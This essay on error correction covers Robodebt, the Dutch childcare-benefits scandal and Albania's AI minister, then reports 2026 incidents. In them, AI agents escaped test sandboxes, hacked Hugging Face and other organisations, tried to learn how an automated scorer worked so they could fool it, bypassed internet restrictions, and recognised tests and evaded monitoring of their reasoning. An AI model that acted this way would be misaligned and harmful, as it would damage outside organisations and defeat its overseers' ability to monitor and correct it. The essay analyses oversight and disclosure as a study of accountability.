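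For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked a random sample of 5,023 American adults what role AI should play in various tasks. About six in ten wanted it to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, but roughly seven in ten thought it should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. Many people evidently accept AI in administration but reject it in politics, although a wrong accusation of fraud may affect a family more than most laws do.

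People also care about who makes the final decision. In a 2020 experiment, Starke and Lünich asked 572 Germans to judge different ways the European Union could make decisions. Participants considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate. They thought a process in which AI and politicians worked together was about as fair and effective as the present one, but less open to participation. A government could therefore win public support for AI by having a minister sign the AI's decisions, even if the minister never changes any of them.

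### Robodebt

Two governments found out what happens when they automate decisions about benefits faster than they can correct mistakes. Neither used anything like today's AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It compared the earnings that recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount each fortnight.

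For example, a student might have earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings while on benefits. The system would have spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and demanded the benefits back. To prove it wrong, she might have needed payslips from several years earlier.

Officials had once checked about 20,000 mismatches a year, but the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week, so every month of delay in stopping it meant about 87,000 more letters. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion in total from more than 400,000 people.

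Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law. From late 2016, newspapers reported complaints from people who had received false demands. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in 2017 that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so the ruling remained unpublished and helped only the person who brought the case. Also in 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness but let it continue.

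The government conceded the case in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, a local government employee, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. It later repaid the money, and a class action won further compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The software did what officials had asked it to do, so a better computer wouldn't necessarily have helped. The officials also had the information they needed, but for four years nobody could force them to act on it.

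### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly during the 2010s. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, often had to repay a whole year's benefit, and some lost their homes.

From 2013 the authority used a statistical model, trained on past cases, to choose applications for inspection. The model considered, among other factors, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined each application that scored highly, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no explanation of the score. The official was supposed to provide human oversight but couldn't tell whether the model had flagged a suspicious payment or the applicant's foreign nationality. The model caused only part of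 the harm. The harsh repayment rules came from parliament's laws and the way officials and judges interpreted them.

The courts were slow here too. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, supported the strict repayment rule until October 2019. In 2017, a lawyer at the tax authority had told it that it was treating parents wrongly, but her managers ignored her. The affected parents and their lawyer persisted. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated their cases, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly demanded documents from the government.

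A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Voters did little to punish the prime minister, Mark Rutte, for the scandal in the election two months later. His party again won the most seats, and he stayed in office. Parents got a correction mainly because reporters could publish, opposition politicians could demand documents and a court could reverse its position.

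Both cases support the claim that open societies can correct themselves, but the corrections took years and the victims had to do much of the work. The cases also show that benefit claimants are at greatest risk, because they have little money for lawyers and voters who never claim benefits may never hear about a faulty letter.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had begun that year on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents. Rama said it would award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but the government had given no details of how humans would oversee it, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

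Diella appears to have much less power than its title suggests. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human politician remained legally in charge. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone. After the appointment, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government hoped to introduce AI in procurement by the autumn of the next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. So far Diella's work has been closer to a spokesperson's than a minister's. It has presented the government's new system of centralised purchasing in a video, as 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports.

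In Diella's first year, the agency that developed it came under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for corruption. The investigation concerns the agency, so it isn't evidence that Diella favoured any bidder.

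But an AI that applies bidding rules correctly can still produce a corrupt result if the rules are rigged. Suppose an official wants his cousin's company to supply the state's ambulances. He could require every bidder to have sold exactly 40 ambulances in the past two years, knowing that only his cousin's company has. The AI would pick that company, and the choice would look fairer than if the official had made it himself. Preventing this requires someone to check who wrote the rules and why.

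Rama has since announced a second system, called Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. He also promised that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns could check it manually, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Letting anyone check the process is a more useful safeguard than an incorruptible minister, because a company that has lost a contract has a strong reason to read every page and knows enough about ambulances to recognise a suspicious requirement. The company still needs a court or review body that can cancel the contract and is independent of the government that signed it.

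## How failures of AI systems came to light in 2026

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal involved simple software. In 2026, far more capable AI agents that companies were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers, though nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Enough documents have since come out to check how error correction worked in practice, including who noticed each failure, whom they told and how long it took.

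### An attack by an unknown culprit

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI, too, did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the next day that its agents were responsible, and it admitted this publicly on 21 July.

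OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise how serious the problem was, and the tests resumed. Companies can evidently miss bad news even when their staff have no dictator to fear.

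OpenAI deserves some credit for confessing within a day. But Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the authorities, as Mowshowitz points out in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, so an investigation might have led to OpenAI anyway. WTOP News reports in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to fight the intrusion.

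OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In July OpenAI had said the agents were looking for secret information that would help them cheat in a test. According to the investigators, the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Anyone who relied on the July account might have tried to prevent another attack by hiding the answers better.

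OpenAI limited what the investigators examined. Wijk and colleagues covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the week when OpenAI failed to notice the attack. Outsiders therefore studied the agents' behavior, and the review of OpenAI's own conduct was left to the company and its advisers. Forlini adds that OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions matter to critics such as the social scientist Hannes Cools, who told the Associated Press that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and that talk of a "rogue" AI takes some of the blame off the company.

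### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that it had found none (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*), but the committee could not check this independently.

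Google confirmed a similar failure only after a press report. During a cybersecurity test in May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian-language news site bzh.life. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* still listed Google among the developers that had disclosed no such failure, so at least seven weeks passed before the public learned of it. KQED warned at the time that the silence of Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers didn't prove they had no failures, which turned out to be right about Google. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also names Meta, but that entry is AI-written and therefore weak evidence.

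### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It reached non-public files, though OpenAI and the government have found no sign that it saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages.

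| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI has found the breach in a review of old test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 15 September | Officials confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
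| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 23 November | The government releases the emails and messages | 157 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

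The government then took nine days to inform its own prime minister. Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute earlier in the year, but it too heard of the breach only on 19 September. An aide to the responsible minister had suggested contacting the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised", so the expectation of questions prompted the government to share the information. The documents that record this suggestion also show that the security chief of the agency that runs Medicare planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides consented. Elected governments like to control bad news too, but this one had to table the documents in parliament after Fatima Payman, a senator from outside the governing party, requested them.

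Monitoring and disclosure have improved in some respects. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its tests as far back as November 2025. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

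### Who could make a company talk

Some of these discoveries needed political freedom, while others happened because a company chose to look and to tell.

| Who | What they brought to light | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisations | Hugging Face announced the attack | Good security staff and freedom to publish |
| Developers | The Medicare breach and Anthropic's three | Goodwill, and fear of exposure |
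| Independent evaluators | Why the agents attacked Hugging Face | An invitation from OpenAI |
| Journalists | Google's failure | A free press |
| Legislators and state prosecutors | Australia's internal messages, and incidents OpenAI hadn't published | Legal powers that the company and the government can't switch off |
| State institutes | Nothing in the Medicare case | Somebody remembering to tell them |
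| Employees | Warning signs in May, which went no further | Managers who understand what they hear |

A Chinese company could have noticed the intruder as easily as Hugging Face did, but it would have taken a bigger risk by announcing the attack if the culprit had turned out to be a company the government favoured.

Legal requirements played little part at first. No American law required OpenAI to tell the public. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The California law also exempts the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

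State attorneys general used their general powers instead. Several demanded answers in a joint letter on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but admitted more than 80 to investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told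 CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

If Bonta's numbers are right, two-thirds of the incidents became known only because a state could compel answers. His power to punish is weaker, since he is asking for up to $2,500 from each of two defendants per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000, less than the $500,000 OpenAI says it spends each day searching its own records for failures. A court could count many more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

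Outsiders also depend on the company's goodwill because they can't easily do that search themselves. OpenAI is using about 7,000 specialised chips to go through some 50 million gigabytes of data that nobody else has. In September it published a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned model behaviour, with six reports (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*), but the company still decides what qualifies. METR, which has documented 44 incidents at major developers, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models and study their training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

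### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI isolated the model that had led the attack and delayed its largest training runs. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

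On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then announced a much broader pause covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

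These decisions must have cost OpenAI money, and no law required them. But on 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, within ten days of new models from Anthropic and Google. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in OpenAI's tests, the new model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. The pause may have improved security around the models, but it evidently didn't make them easier to supervise. Competition also makes long pauses less likely. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop development at certain danger points.

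The US government also relied on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord has still had some effect. In November OpenAI cited it when agreeing to let four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) examine unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This access goes well beyond a six-day visit. But California had sued OpenAI the same week, so the accord wasn't the only pressure on the company. The accord also gives the evaluators no legal right to continue if OpenAI withdraws its agreement.

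### What China reports, and to whom

Much less is public about failures at Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian competitor, alleged in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Foreigners can run such tests on any model they can download, so Chinese companies that release their models openly get some outside scrutiny whatever their government wants. But the failures at OpenAI happened inside the company before any release, and foreigners have no comparable way to learn about failures inside Alibaba.

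China has reporting duties too, and on paper some are stricter than California's. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, generally within four hours. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count if it did enough damage. Since 2021, companies have also had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours.

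These reports go to the state, which cares who hears first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba discovered a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a program that servers all over the world use, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company hadn't reported the flaw to the ministry promptly. Security researchers normally report flaws to a program's maintainers, as the engineer did, and the report made servers around the world safer.

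A Chinese official may therefore learn of an AI failure sooner than an Australian minister did, which helps when the government wants the fault repaired. But the public, foreign victims and other developers whose systems have the same fault have to rely on the official to tell them.

The two governments have started to address part of this problem. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require either government to tell its own citizens anything.

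### Why the counts can't be compared

The number of failures the public hears about is

failures × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody publishes.

Suppose laboratories in one country have 100 failures, notice 80 and publish 27, while laboratories in another have 200, also notice 80 and publish one. The second country has twice as many failures, but the first has 27 times as many published ones. A higher number of published American failures therefore can't show that American AI is less safe, and the lack of published Chinese failures can't show that China fails to correct its mistakes. The American figures also differ from each other because Bonta counts losses of control, METR counts several kinds of misbehaviour at several companies, and OpenAI counts organisations it has notified.

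Disclosing failures doesn't prove that a developer controls its systems either. OpenAI had already published its long report on Hugging Face and strengthened its security when the agent escaped on 20 September. According to California's complaint, the company detected the escape within minutes, but nobody stopped the training run for another two hours. On 3 December OpenAI acknowledged that a model can pass safety tests and behave differently in real use, partly because capable models recognise when they are being tested, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports. A developer could therefore publish every failure it finds and still miss those that occur only outside tests.
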